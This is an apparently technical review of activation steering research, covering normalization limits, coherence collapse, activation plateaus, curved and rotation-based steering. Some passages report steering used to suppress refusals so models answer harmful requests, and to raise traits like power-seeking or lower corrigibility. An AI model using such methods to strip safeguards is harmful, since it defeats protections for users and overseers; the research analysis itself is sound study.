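The simplified model can't explain why cross-entropy levels off. Its scores grow without bound, so its cross-entropy eventually grows in proportion to α. The levelling off comes from normalization, and the proof is short. In a pre-norm transformer, the final activation after steering is

h_final = h + αv + R(α)

where R(α) is the sum of everything the later layers add. Each of those layers reads a normalized input, which has a bounded length however large α is, so R(α) is bounded too. Normalization ignores the length of a vector, so dividing by α changes nothing:

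Norm(h_final) = Norm(v + (h + R(α))/α) → Norm(v) as α → ∞

The token scores therefore approach U·Norm(v), which depends on the steering vector and the model's weights but not on the prompt. As α → −∞, they approach U·Norm(−v). With RMSNorm, this flips the sign of every score, so the least likely token at one extreme is the most likely at the other.

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) observed this limit in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* while exploring activation space along straight lines. Far out on a line, a block of layers approached f(x) = x + c for some constant c, so it added the same vector regardless of the original activation. They switched to circles around the origin, which keep the activation's length fixed.

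Any nonzero vector has such a limit, including a random one. A model can also lose most of the information about the prompt well before the limit. Suppose h + R(α) has length 100 and is perpendicular to a steering vector v of length 5. The final activation is 45° from v at α = 20 and 6° from it at α = 200. By then almost every prompt gives nearly the same next-token distribution, and the text would be incoherent whether or not natural activations lie on a curved manifold.

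### How quickly text becomes incoherent

Cross-entropy on existing text doesn't directly measure the quality of what a steered model writes. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, steered Qwen3.5-27B while it answered 313 harmful requests, and GPT-4o-mini scored each answer's coherence from 0 to 100. A clear refusal can count as coherent. Answers passed if they scored above 50:

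| α | Answers that passed | Mean coherence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 313 of 313 | 94.05 |
| 3 | 63 of 313 | 26.43 |
| 5 | 4 of 313 | 4.30 |

Cao and colleagues' coefficient of 3 was a larger intervention than it sounds, because they added a vector at each of the first sixteen layers and did not scale the vectors to length one. Each addition stays in the residual stream, so after those layers the activation contained three times the sum of the sixteen vectors, plus the layers' responses to them. In a control experiment on the same model, they used α = 3 with vectors from a different source, added at only four later layers, and all 313 answers passed.

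The effect of a steering coefficient α depends on the length of the step, α‖v‖, relative to the length of the activation, ‖h‖, so coefficients from different studies can't be compared on their own. Taimeskhanov and colleagues plotted token probabilities up to α = 200 for unscaled vectors and up to α = 2,000 for vectors of length one, and found the same kind of rise and fall in both. To make steering strength interpretable, a study needs to report the lengths of v and h as well as α, along with the layers and token positions where the vector was added.

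Even with comparable steps, the damage depends on the direction of steering. *Steering at the Source* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B lost coherence at smaller strengths, and more steeply, when steering amplified a personality trait than when it suppressed one. Scores on knowledge and fluency benchmarks did not predict the collapse. Either curvature or softmax could cause this asymmetry. In the three-token example, cross-entropy rises by 0.088 at α = 1 and 0.042 at α = −1, and by 3.13 at α = 4 and 0.34 at α = −4. Amplification raises it more because it moves most of the probability onto words that were rare, while suppression only removes a little probability from them.

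Strong steering can also make answers much longer. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), one of three methods for making a model more compassionate lengthened its answers from about 360 tokens to about 1,000 once α reached 4. The other two produced answers no longer than the unsteered model's with an aligned system prompt. Prompting may avoid much of the damage that steering does to coherence. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports average coherence scores of 49.3 for steering and about 88 for prompting.

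### Flat regions around natural activations

A small step may do almost nothing, as Janiak and colleagues found for steps between unrelated prompts. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) study these flat regions, known as activation plateaus, along concept directions. They rotated the layer-2 activation towards a direction without changing its length and measured how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moved. The "plateau-breaking angle" is the smallest rotation that moves this later activation by more than a set threshold.

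They compared difference-of-means directions with mixtures of two such directions. If the downstream map were linear up to the threshold, the plateau's boundary would be an ellipse. They fitted the more general curve

|x|ᵖ + |y|ᵖ = 1

where x and y measure the turn towards each direction, as a fraction of the turn that breaks the plateau in that direction alone. An exponent of p = 2 gives an ellipse, and a larger p means that mixtures have to go further than pure directions. Across 318 pairs of concepts in Gemma-2-9B, the median exponent was 2.30. For random directions, and for average differences between randomly paired activations, it was 2.02. Five other models also had exponents above 2 for concept directions.

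The models therefore respond differently to concept directions than to mixtures of them, but the difference is small. At p = 2.3, an equal mixture has to go about 5% further than a pure direction, measured by the sine of the angle. If each direction had its own independent threshold, the mixture would have to go 41% further.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim interpret the result as error correction, in which later layers suppress small amounts of interference but let real features through. They acknowledge that natural activations may instead lie on a manifold, with the layers returning small departures to it. Under either explanation, a Jacobian computed on the plateau underestimates the effect of a longer step. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured the movement before the model computed probabilities, so a plateau can also produce an S-shaped response without softmax.

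Finlayson and colleagues mapped these regions by moving an activation around a circle and measuring how fast the output of a few layers changed. Natural activations sat in basins where the output changed slowly, usually separated by barriers where it changed faster. Pairs of synthetic activations, which had statistics similar to natural ones but were not produced from text, mostly shared a basin. On this account, steering works by moving an activation from one basin to another, and fails if the step is too short or too long.

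They tested this by steering Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese. One method used a single coefficient tuned on 1,000 activations. The other chose a coefficient for each activation so that it landed at the bottom of the next basin. On web text unlike the tuning data, the most likely next token was as follows:

| Choice of coefficient | Chinese | Clearly not Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| One tuned value | 74.8% | 8.2% |
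| Bottom of the next basin | 77.9% | 6.6% |
| Best value for each activation, found by checking the output | 82.4% | 3.9% |

The gain was smaller on text similar to the tuning data. The simplified model also predicts that the best coefficient varies by context, so adaptive steering could have an advantage even without basins. But Finlayson and colleagues located their targets by measuring how a few middle layers stretch activation space, without looking at the output, so the basins do carry information about how far to steer.

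*In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) also adapts the strength to each input, according to how far the input lies within the distribution of known activations. The paper reports coherent text without collapse. This result, too, fits more than one explanation, because limiting the step also limits how much information about the prompt is lost.

### Telling the explanations apart

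Softmax is the easiest cause to remove, because researchers can plot the difference between the scores of two fixed tokens, which equals the log of the ratio of their probabilities. In the simplified model, this difference is a straight line in α. In the three-token example, the log-ratio of "ecstatic" to "happy" rises by 1 for each unit of α, even while the probability of "happy" rises and falls. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) uses the linear representation hypothesis to derive a similar straight line for the log-odds of two concepts.

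Single tokens are safer to use than whole concepts. The log-odds of "happy or ecstatic" against "the" rise by 1.16 over the first unit of α and by 1.78 over the fourth. The rise gets larger because the mix of words within the concept changes, not because of the map to scores.

*Why Steering Works* (2026) argues that steering moves activations off the manifold. Its evidence is the log-odds of good versus bad outcomes on general tasks, measured while steering a model's preferences. The steering vectors typically have almost no component along the direction that decides between these outcomes, so if the scores were linear in the activation, steering would leave the log-odds nearly unchanged. In real models they do change, and the paper models this by assuming a "manifold-validity decay", in which the original log-odds shrink as the activation moves away from the manifold. The fits typically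 have an R² above 0.97.

Softmax can't explain a decay in these log-odds, but normalization can. Suppose the log-odds are β before steering, and the vector is perpendicular both to the activation and to the direction that decides the outcome. Normalization at the final layer alone changes them to

β / √(1 + (α‖v‖/‖h‖)²)

This is 71% of β when the step is as long as the activation, and 24% when it is four times as long. A close fit to a smooth decay therefore doesn't show that the manifold caused the decay.

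Normalization can make a score difference rise and then fall as the steering coefficient grows. Suppose an activation has length 100 and a score difference of 2, and steering adds a step perpendicular to the activation. The difference would grow by 0.02 per unit of the step without normalization, but with it the difference peaks at 2.83 when the step's length is 100, then falls back towards 2.

Steering at the final layer gives a baseline for this effect. Only normalization and the matrix U come after it, so researchers can calculate the whole response from h, v and the weights. If steering at an earlier layer bends the response in a way this calculation doesn't reproduce, the extra bend must come from the layers in between, including their normalization steps. Rerunning those layers with each normalization denominator fixed at its unsteered value would show how much of the bend depends on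 rescaling, though only roughly, because fixing the denominators also gives the layers unusually large inputs.

Neither measurement shows whether leaving the manifold matters. To test this, researchers need pairs of steps that have the same length, turn the activation by the same angle and have the same predicted first-order effect on the output, but end at different distances from natural activations. Curved steering is one way to construct such pairs. If the step that ends further away consistently does more damage, that supports the manifold explanation.

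Researchers also need a measure of distance from natural activations that doesn't depend on the model's output. Finlayson and colleagues found one candidate, the change in an activation's length across layers. Natural activations usually grow moderately through a block of layers, while synthetic ones with the same mean and covariance often shrink. At the best layer of each model, this difference separated the two kinds with an AUROC of 0.965 to 0.997, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. Before applying this test to steered activations, researchers should rescale them to their original length, because the same addition by the layers lengthens a longer activation by a smaller proportion.

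## Steering along the curve instead of across it

If steering damages a model's output by pushing activations off the manifold, steering along a curve fitted to natural activations should do less damage than steering along a straight line between the same endpoints. Four papers from 2026 tested versions of this idea and all report gains, but some of the gains may come from other differences between the two methods.

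### One curve for activations and another for outputs

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (May 2026), Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They recorded the activation at the last token in layer 28, reduced it to 64 principal components, and averaged the results over all questions with the same answer. They then fitted a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces, through the seven averages. They did the same for months, letters and ages.

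They also fitted a curve to the model's outputs. For weekdays, an output is a list of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for all other tokens together. The distance between two outputs p and q is the Hellinger distance,

d(p, q) = ‖√p − √q‖/√2

which is 0 for identical outputs and 1 for outputs with nothing in common. The model gives most of its leftover probability to neighbouring days, so the outputs form a ring as well.

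Distances along the activation curve correlated closely with distances along the output curve. Straight-line distances between the same activations did worse:

| Correlation with distance along the output curve | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance along the activation curve | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Straight-line distance | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.36 |

These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Suppose the averages for the 91 ages were all equally far apart, so that 20 was no closer to 21 than to 90. A curve drawn through them in order of age would still have steps of roughly equal length, and so would a similar curve through the outputs. Distances along both curves would be proportional to the difference in age, so they would correlate almost perfectly, even though straight-line distances would show no pattern. The results for ages are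 close to this. For weekdays and months, the order does come from the data, because Wurgaft and colleagues placed each average by its angle in the first two principal components.

Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* points out that the geometry of activations need not match the geometry of outputs, since moving along a path through activations could change the output in messy, unrelated ways. Steering tests for a match more directly than correlations do.

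### Steering from one day to another

Wurgaft and colleagues moved the activation through 50 points on the curve between two days and averaged the outputs over 16 questions. As they moved along the curve from Monday to Friday, probability passed through Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday in turn. When they followed the straight line between the same endpoints, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and near the middle, unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any single day.

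To measure how natural a steered output p was, they found the nearest point q on the output curve and computed −log Σ√(pᵢqᵢ). They added this up over the 50 points:

| Total distance from natural outputs | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curved path | 0.34 | 0.36 | 2.42 | 5.21 |
| Straight path | 0.93 | 1.09 | 6.95 | 13.49 |

The straight path's total is 2.6 to 3.0 times as large as the curved path's in every task, but the totals themselves vary much more between tasks. The sum Σ√(pᵢqᵢ) measures the overlap between two outputs and equals 1 when they are identical. Dividing the totals by 50 gives an average overlap of about 98% for the straight weekday path and 76% for the straight path between ages, compared with 99% and 90% for the curved paths. Even the straight path was therefore usually close to natural outputs for weekdays.

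Another difference between the methods is that the straight one replaced the whole activation, while the curved one replaced only the 64 principal components and kept the rest of the original activation. This should make almost no difference for weekdays, because the activations for the 49 distinct questions can vary in at most 48 directions, so the 64 components should contain all the variation among them. The same is true of the 48 questions about letters. It could matter for the 909 questions about ages, but the curved path's relative advantage was smallest there, so this difference probably doesn't explain the result.

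The fitted curve describes the manifold, but the outputs also depend on the last few layers. Steering results are therefore evidence about how the manifold and those layers interact.

The method also worked for a geometry that the model could only have learned from its prompt. Wurgaft and colleagues assigned arbitrary words to the squares of a 5 × 5 grid, gave the model 2,048 words from a random walk on it, and fitted a surface to the activations. Moving along one coordinate of the surface shifted the predicted position vertically on the grid while the horizontal position stayed nearly the same, and moving along the other did the reverse. Steering in a straight line again produced jumps.

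### From natural outputs back to activations

The reverse test starts from the outputs. Wurgaft and colleagues chose 20 points along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce them. The search began on the straight line between the two averages and could change 32 of the principal components. They then measured how well the resulting path matched the activation curve:

| R² with the activation curve | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
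|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path found from outputs | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| Straight line | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

The search bent the path towards the natural activation curve, although it didn't have to. A weekday output has only seven probabilities that can vary freely, so with 32 coordinates, many different activations could produce the same output. The match is only partial, and the R² doesn't count departures in directions along which the activation curve hardly extends. The result for ages leaves more than half the variance unexplained.

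### Three measures of distance

Wurgaft and colleagues describe straight, curved and output-based steering as shortest paths under three measures of distance. Each measure assigns a length to a small step δ from an activation h:

- **Flat:** the length is ‖δ‖, so the shortest path is a straight line.
- **Density-based:** the length is ‖δ‖/√(aρ(h) + b), where ρ(h) is the density of natural activations at h, and a and b are positive constants. Steps through empty regions count as longer, so the shortest path tends to follow the manifold.
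- **Pulled back from outputs:** the length is √(‖Jδ‖² + ε‖δ‖²), where J is the Jacobian of the square roots of the output probabilities and ε is a small constant. A step is roughly as long as the change it causes in the output.

On the idealised weekday circle, the arc from Monday to Thursday is 1.38 times as long as the chord. The density-based measure therefore makes the arc shorter only if it weights steps through the interior, on average, more than 1.38 times as heavily as steps on the circle. Between neighbouring days, the flat and density-based measures give almost the same path.

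The pulled-back measure does not by itself produce a path that goes through the days in order. The shortest Hellinger path from an output of 100% "Monday" to one of 100% "Thursday" is half Monday and half Thursday at its midpoint, and Tuesday never appears. To get an ordered path, Wurgaft and colleagues required the outputs to follow the fitted output curve. When they dropped this requirement in a small image model that predicts a car's position in a valley, the activation path left the manifold. The reverse test therefore recovers the activation curve only if researchers specify that the outputs should change in the natural order.

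(The image model is weak evidence for the reverse test itself. Wurgaft and colleagues calculated its outputs from each activation's distance to points on the fitted activation curve, so matching natural outputs pulls activations back to the curve almost by definition.)

### Learning a path without labels

Manifold steering requires labelled answers and, for letters and ages, a known order. In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) tried to remove both requirements. They trained an encoder, a small network that turns activations into shorter vectors, so that distances between the vectors matched Hellinger distances between the model's outputs. This training needs a list of possible answers, such as the seven days, but no label for each question. They then searched for the shortest path using the encoder's distances, which approximate the pulled-back measure.

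They compared this learned path with a straight line and a fitted spline on the same four tasks, using the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B:

| | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from natural outputs: straight line | 0.101 | 0.112 | 0.026 | 0.188 |
| Distance from natural outputs: fitted spline | 0.101 | 0.115 | 0.023 | 0.208 |
| Distance from natural outputs: learned path | 0.009 | 0.046 | 0.035 | 0.531 |
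| Final probability of the target: line or spline | 4.9% | 12.8% | 6.0% | 13.8% |
| Final probability of the target: learned path | 20.2% | 46.7% | 7.4% | 78.5% |

Here both the straight line and the spline replaced only 64 principal components, and they scored almost the same. Neither path steered the model well, so the similar scores may not contradict Wurgaft and colleagues' result. Oozeer and colleagues used 21 paraphrases of each weekday question, so 64 components probably missed part of what distinguished the answers. Information about the original answer could then have remained in the part of the activation that was not replaced.

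The learned path steered much more strongly, but it replaced the whole activation. Oozeer and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't a like-for-like comparison, and they leave testing a straight path through the full activation space to future work. That control matters because the learned path may itself be nearly straight. The search started from a straight line, and when they trained encoders in the 64-dimensional subspace, on weekdays and months, the results almost matched those of the straight line there.

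For weekdays, they also computed the pulled-back measure exactly, by differentiating through the last few layers. The resulting path differed from the encoder's by 0.2% of the distance between the endpoints on average. This agreement is impressive only if both paths moved well away from the straight line. For ages, the learned path passed through only 14% of the intermediate ages, compared with 95% for the spline. This resembles the jumps Wurgaft and colleagues saw on their straight paths.

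### Curveball steering

Curveball steering, which Raval and colleagues introduced in March 2026, needs two labelled groups of activations but no order. It relies on a polynomial kernel,

k(x, y) = (x·y + γ)ᵖ, with p = 2 or 3

which equals the dot product of two expanded vectors whose entries are products of up to p of the original coordinates. A straight line in the expanded space can correspond to a curve in activation space. The method has four steps:

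1. Find the main directions in which the labelled activations vary in the expanded space.
2. Average each group there, subtract one average from the other, and scale the difference to length one.
3. For each new token, convert the activation to these coordinates, add α times the difference, and convert the result back approximately.
4. Add back whatever part of the original activation the conversion had lost.

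In the synthetic test on spheres of radius 10/κ, straight and curved steering performed similarly below κ = 2, and straight steering broke down above about κ = 8. These values depend on the step sizes tested, because the effect of curvature depends on how large the step is relative to the radius. Curveball steering came about as close to the target group as straight steering, or closer, in 72.9% of the combinations of curvature and steering strength.

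The results on language models are more mixed. The first four rows give the largest increase in the probability of choosing the answer that shows the behaviour, in percentage points. The others give the increase in a trait score out of 100, as judged by a language model:

| | Llama-3.2-1B: straight | Llama-3.2-1B: Curveball | Phi-3.5-mini: straight | Phi-3.5-mini: Curveball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
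| Power-seeking | 16 | 47 | 2.9 | 14.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 15 | 28 | 2.3 | 6.7 |
| Self-awareness | 14 | 24 | 0.6 | 25.4 |
| Corrigibility | 21 | 17 | 2.1 | 93.4 |
| Excitement | 41.4 | 37.9 | 90 | 90 |
| Humour | 54.9 | 28.2 | 85 | 75 |
| Rudeness | 85.7 | 26.1 | 61 | 100 |
| Sadness | 15.4 | 19.5 | 85 | 100 |

Curveball did better in ten of the sixteen comparisons and straight steering in five, so the abstract's statement that Curveball "consistently outperforms" linear steering is too strong. The steering strengths also may not be comparable, because α multiplies a unit vector in the expanded space for Curveball and in activation space for straight steering. Straight steering barely affected Phi's multiple-choice answers but raised its trait scores by 61 to 90 points, so the steps in the multiple-choice tests may have been too small.

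Curveball's gains may also come from varying the size of its step from one activation to the next. Raval and colleagues measured the rank correlation between step size and the activation's distance from its paired target. The correlation was between 0.38 and 0.54 for self-awareness, wealth-seeking and power-seeking, where Curveball clearly won on Llama. It was −0.42 for corrigibility, where Curveball lost, and between 0.00 and 0.14 for the four traits, where it lost three times out of four. Eight concepts are too few to settle the question, but the pattern suggests that a straight vector with a separate coefficient for each activation could recover some of the advantage.

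### Personas and nearly flat regions

If curvature explains the gains, they should disappear where the manifold is nearly flat. *PersonaManifold* (September 2026), by Xu, Xu and Wu, tests this with about 2,000 personas in three language models. For each persona, they averaged activations over 40 questions and subtracted the average without a persona. They linked each persona to its nearest neighbours, found the shortest route between two personas through these links, and smoothed it into a curve. They compared steering along this curve with steering along a straight line.

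The ratio of curved to straight distance served as their predictor. They compared the quarter of persona pairs with the highest ratios with the quarter with the lowest. Coherence here is the average similarity between a steered model's responses over 20 turns of dialogue:

| Coherence, straight → curved | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest ratios | 0.58 → 0.72 | 0.55 → 0.69 | 0.53 → 0.66 |
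| Lowest ratios | 0.68 → 0.70 | 0.66 → 0.68 | 0.64 → 0.65 |

The gain almost vanishes for the nearly flat pairs because straight steering does much better there. Human ratings of naturalness, on a scale from 1 to 5, follow the same pattern. For pairs with high ratios, curved steering scored 3.91 and straight steering scored 3.18. For pairs with low ratios, the scores were 3.72 and 3.65. Most of the damage for pairs with high ratios was in the middle of the straight path, where coherence fell to 0.43, from 0.72 at the ends. On the curved path it fell only to 0.66.

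*PersonaManifold* recommends curved steering when the ratio is above 1.2, as it is for about 60% of random pairs. On a circular arc, a ratio of 1.2 means the tangent turns by nearly 120° between the endpoints. On the weekday circle, steps of one or two days fall below this threshold, and three-day steps exceed it.

However, the ratio depends on how the personas are distributed as well as on curvature. When computing curved distances, Xu and colleagues count a step as longer if personas vary little in its direction, so the ratio can differ between pairs even in a flat cloud of points that is stretched in some directions. The route from neighbour to neighbour may also zigzag through sparse regions, because there are only 2,000 personas and they vary in roughly 15 to 23 dimensions. A high ratio therefore suggests that the straight line crosses a region with few personas, which could happen with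 or without a curved manifold. The ratio can still help predict when straight steering will fail.

### Matching the strength

Steering along a straight line between two personas shortens the steering vector in the middle if the personas point in different directions. The curved method in *PersonaManifold* keeps the vector's length close to that of the endpoints. This could give it an advantage unrelated to the path, but the effect seems small. A baseline that avoids the loss of length by rotating from one persona to the other raised coherence by only 0.02 to 0.03 over the straight line for the pairs with high ratios. In Llama, curved steering with a fixed coefficient still reached 0.69.

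Steering interventions of equal length can have different side effects. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares methods more strictly, by raising each one's strength until it causes the same amount of side effects. The paper applies this to 14 directions, ranging from those that suit a probe to the difference-of-means vector. A first-order formula predicts each direction's relative effect as its cosine with the difference-of-means vector times the relative strength that the side-effect limit allows. Predicted and measured effects correlated at 0.91 to 1.00 in the six cases tested, which suggests that the downstream map was close enough to linear at those strengths for the first-order formula to work well. None of the four comparisons of curved and straight paths matches side effects in this way.

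Researchers can also improve the straight baseline. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* identifies the directions in which the loss curves most sharply as a steering vector changes, and removes the vector's component along them. Across 36 conditions, this reduced the curvature of the loss along the vector by a median factor of 4. The new vector was typically less than 3% shorter than the old one and had a cosine similarity of more than 0.974 with it. A slightly different straight step can therefore avoid part of the curvature in the downstream map.

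### Small steps and intermediate outputs

Most of these comparisons are between a path along the curve and a chord across a long stretch of it, so they provide little evidence about small tangent steps. Two thirds of all pairs of weekdays are two or three days apart, and two random ages between 10 and 100 are on average about 30 years apart. Wurgaft and colleagues averaged their results over pairs, so the averages don't show how much of the gain remains between neighbours. That gain should be small on the idealised circle, and the nearly flat pairs in *PersonaManifold* are the best evidence so far that this holds in real models.

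Fitting a curve is also harder for the concepts that people most often want to steer. Weekdays have a natural order, and the model's next token shows which day the model has reached. Wurgaft and colleagues leave refusal and sycophancy to future work because the outputs would reflect them less directly. With only two labelled averages, such as refusal and compliance, infinitely many curves fit equally well. Curveball uses its kernel to select one, so the choice of kernel is an assumption about the curve's shape.

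Even when a curve is available, natural intermediate outputs may not be the goal. The straight and curved paths for weekdays end at the same average, so someone who only wants the model to answer "Thursday" can use the straight path. The output curve is also a narrow standard of naturalness. By that standard, an even split between Monday and Thursday is unnatural, although it would be a sensible answer to an ambiguous question, and Gupta and colleagues found that uncertain prompts do move activations inside the ring.

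The path matters more when people want a partial effect. In one *PersonaManifold* example, Xu and colleagues steered a model from the persona of a conflict-averse paediatrician to that of a confrontational trial lawyer and asked how it would respond to public criticism from a colleague. Halfway along the straight line, the model both welcomed and strongly rejected the criticism. Halfway along the curve, it calmly acknowledged the valid points and asked for a follow-up meeting to present its evidence.

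## Steering by rotation instead of addition

Adding a vector to an activation changes both its direction and its length. Rotation steering turns the activation towards a concept direction but keeps its length, so the activation moves along an arc around the origin instead of a straight line. Rotation seems more natural than addition because layers normalize their inputs. Researchers who use it report that it steers more steadily than addition, but their experiments suggest that this comes mostly from better control over how far each activation turns, and that keeping the length contributes little.

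### Turning an activation within a plane

Vu and Nguyen introduced Angular Steering in October 2025. It has four steps:

1. Compute a difference-of-means vector after each normalization step in the model. Take the one that is most similar to the others on average, and scale it to length one. This is the concept direction v.
2. Find the direction in which these vectors vary most from layer to layer, remove its component along v, and scale the rest to length one. This gives a second axis, b.
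3. Split each activation h into a part p that lies in the plane of v and b, and a part outside it.
4. Turn p until it makes a target angle θ with v, then add back the part outside the plane.

As a formula,

h′ = h − p + ‖p‖(cos θ · v + sin θ · b), where p = (v·h)v + (b·h)b

To turn activations *by* an angle φ instead of *to* a target, multiply h by the rotation matrix

R(φ) = I + (cos φ − 1)(vvᵀ + bbᵀ) + sin φ (bvᵀ − vbᵀ)

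Rotating an activation by an angle φ in the plane changes its coordinates there from (x, y) to (x cos φ − y sin φ, x sin φ + y cos φ). Its component orthogonal to the plane stays the same.

For example, take an activation with a coordinate of 3 along v, 4 along b and 12 in some direction outside the plane. Its length is 13. The part in the plane has length 5 and makes an angle of 53.1° with v. A target of θ = 0° therefore requires a turn of −53.1°, whose cosine is 0.6 and whose sine is −0.8:

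- new coordinate along v: 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5
- new coordinate along b: −3 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.6 = 0

The result is (5, 0, 12), which still has length 13. The whole activation turns by only 19.8°, because most of it lies outside the plane. Its cosine with v rises from 0.23 to 0.38, the highest value any target angle can give.

Vu and Nguyen applied this rotation at every normalization step in six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, varying θ around the full circle in steps of 10°. The models became more likely to refuse requests on one side of the circle and less likely on the opposite side, though the effect was weak in Gemma-2-9B. Rotating activations in a random plane had little effect in five of the six models, so the choice of plane matters. The two smallest models often wrote incoherent text. An adaptive version, which rotates only activations with a positive component along v, largely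 fixed this.

The method doesn't quite preserve the geometry that motivates it. Vu and Nguyen rotate activations after normalization has applied its learned gains, when natural activations lie on an ellipsoid. A rotation that preserves an activation's length will usually move it off that ellipsoid.

### When addition is a special case

Vu and Nguyen describe addition and direction removal as special cases of rotation. Adding αv to h and rescaling to the original length rotates h within the plane that contains h and v. Removing the component along v and rescaling rotates h to exactly 90° from v. With the right α, addition can reach any angle from v strictly between 0° and 180°.

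Rotation includes addition as a special case only if the activation is rescaled to its original length after the addition and the rotation plane contains the activation itself, which means a different plane for each activation. Angular Steering normally uses one fixed plane, so it does not include addition in this way. In the example above, adding 2.27v and rescaling gives (5, 3.79, 11.38). This result has the same length and the same cosine with v as the fixed-plane result, but the activation turns by only 9.3° instead of 19.8°. The fixed-plane rotation is larger because it removes the coordinate along b, while rescaling after addition shrinks the coordinates other than the one along v by only 5%.

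Vu and Nguyen also compared addition and adaptive rotation directly, using the plane through each activation. After tuning, the two methods scored the same in each of the six models on two of the three measures of refusal, and differed by at most two percentage points on the third. Addition was harder to tune because it needed a coefficient for each layer, with no upper limit on the search range, while rotation needed one angle.

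They prefer the fixed plane because it gave more stable text. In Qwen2.5-7B, the highest perplexity at any angle was 2.7 in the fixed plane and 33.5 in the plane through each activation. They attribute this to the fixed plane isolating the concept from unrelated features. But the comparison changes the size of the intervention as well as the plane, because the same θ is a much larger intervention in the plane that contains the whole activation. In that plane, a target of 0° replaces h with ‖h‖v, which points in the same direction whatever the prompt. Rotating in the fixed plane leaves the component of h outside the plane unchanged.

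### Rotating only at some layers

Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Selective Steering*, limit the intervention in another way. They rotate activations at a layer only if

(μ₁·v)(μ₀·v) < 0

where μ₁ and μ₀ are that layer's average activations with and without the concept. The two averages must therefore lie on opposite sides of zero along v. This is not a measure of how well the layer separates the classes. Averages at 5 and 9 fail the test, while averages at −1 and 1 pass, although they are closer together. The rule does suit rotation, which pivots around the origin. A half-turn exchanges −1 and 1, but sends 5 and 9 to −5 and −9, far from either class.

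In three models, rotating at the selected layers made the model answer harmful requests 1.5 to 2.4 times as often as rotating at every layer by the same angle, according to a classifier. Both almost eliminated refusals, but rotating at every layer made the text less coherent. Rotating at a random half of the layers, or only in the first half of the model, had almost no effect. These comparisons are biased towards the selected layers, because Dang and Ngo chose the angle that worked best for those layers. The evidence for reduced side effects is clearer. Qwen2.5-3B scored 88% on a set of maths questions both without steering and with Selective Steering, but 0% with ordinary Angular Steering, when each method used its most effective angle.

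Dang and Ngo attribute part of the gain to length, arguing that Angular Steering's formula changes the length of an activation. They prove that the formula changes an activation even at θ = 0, and infer that its length must have changed. This doesn't follow, because at θ = 0 the formula turns p towards v, and different vectors can be equally long, as (3, 4, 12) and (5, 0, 12) are. The formula keeps the length of the part inside the plane and leaves the part outside unchanged, so by Pythagoras the total length can't change.

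Their experiment on length therefore really compares turning to an angle with turning by an angle. Turning to an angle gives every activation the same direction in the plane, while turning by an angle preserves the differences between their directions. The second method worked far better at the angle they used, which they had again chosen for that method.

Their results are also weak evidence about addition. Addition and ordinary Angular Steering have identical scores on all four behavioural measures in all eight models, so the two baselines probably ran the same operation.

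### The shortest turn and the least costly turn

Spherical steering, which Zejia You and colleagues proposed in 2026, avoids the detour through a fixed plane. It uses the shortest turn that gives the activation a chosen cosine c′ with the concept direction:

h′ = ‖h‖(c′v + √(1 − c′²) · u)

Here u is the unit vector along the part of h perpendicular to v. Computer graphics programmers have long used the same operation, called spherical linear interpolation, or slerp.

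Many other activations have the same length and the same cosine with v. They form a circle of latitude around v, or a higher-dimensional version of one. In May 2026, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, proposed a method called COAST that chooses among these points. It looks for the one that minimises

(h′ − h)ᵀ Σ (h′ − h)

where Σ is the average of xxᵀ over activations x from 100,000 tokens of web text. This quantity, which they call collateral damage, estimates how much steering changes other features, with more weight on features that are often or strongly active. If all directions cost the same, the best point is the slerp one.

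The two methods gave nearly the same results. Across four models, average accuracy on six benchmarks differed by at most 0.33 percentage points, and steering success by about two points. This is a weak test of the idea, because Nguyen and colleagues take only one optimisation step from the slerp point.

Their other evidence is a correlation stronger than −0.9 between collateral damage and accuracy in Qwen2.5-14B. Each data point is one method at one steering strength. Much of the correlation may therefore arise because larger interventions do more harm, and the distance from h to h′ might predict accuracy about as well.

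COAST also treats natural variation in nearly the opposite way to curved steering. Wurgaft and colleagues' density-based measure penalises steps through empty regions, which keeps paths near the activation manifold. COAST penalises steps in directions where natural activations vary most. On a weekday circle centred at the origin, it would penalise a step within the circle's plane more than an equally long step out of the plane, where there are no natural activations. This protects the activation's current meaning but does not necessarily keep the activation natural.

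Nguyen and colleagues report that COAST steers much more effectively than Angular Steering, but the two methods differ in more than geometry. COAST and slerp used a separate concept direction at each intervention point, while Angular Steering used one throughout. COAST and slerp also multiplied the target cosine by the magnitude of each activation's current cosine, so an activation nearly perpendicular to the concept hardly moved.

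### Six operations at matched angles

Aparin and Gaintseva ran the most direct test in June 2026. They gave every method the same difference-of-means direction, computed from 256 pairs of examples, and varied only what the method did with it:

| Operation | Keeps the length? | Same final cosine for every token? |
|---|---|---|
| Addition with one coefficient | No | No |
| Addition with one coefficient, then rescaling | Yes | No |
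| Addition with a coefficient matched to each token | No | Yes |
| Spherical steering | Yes | Yes |
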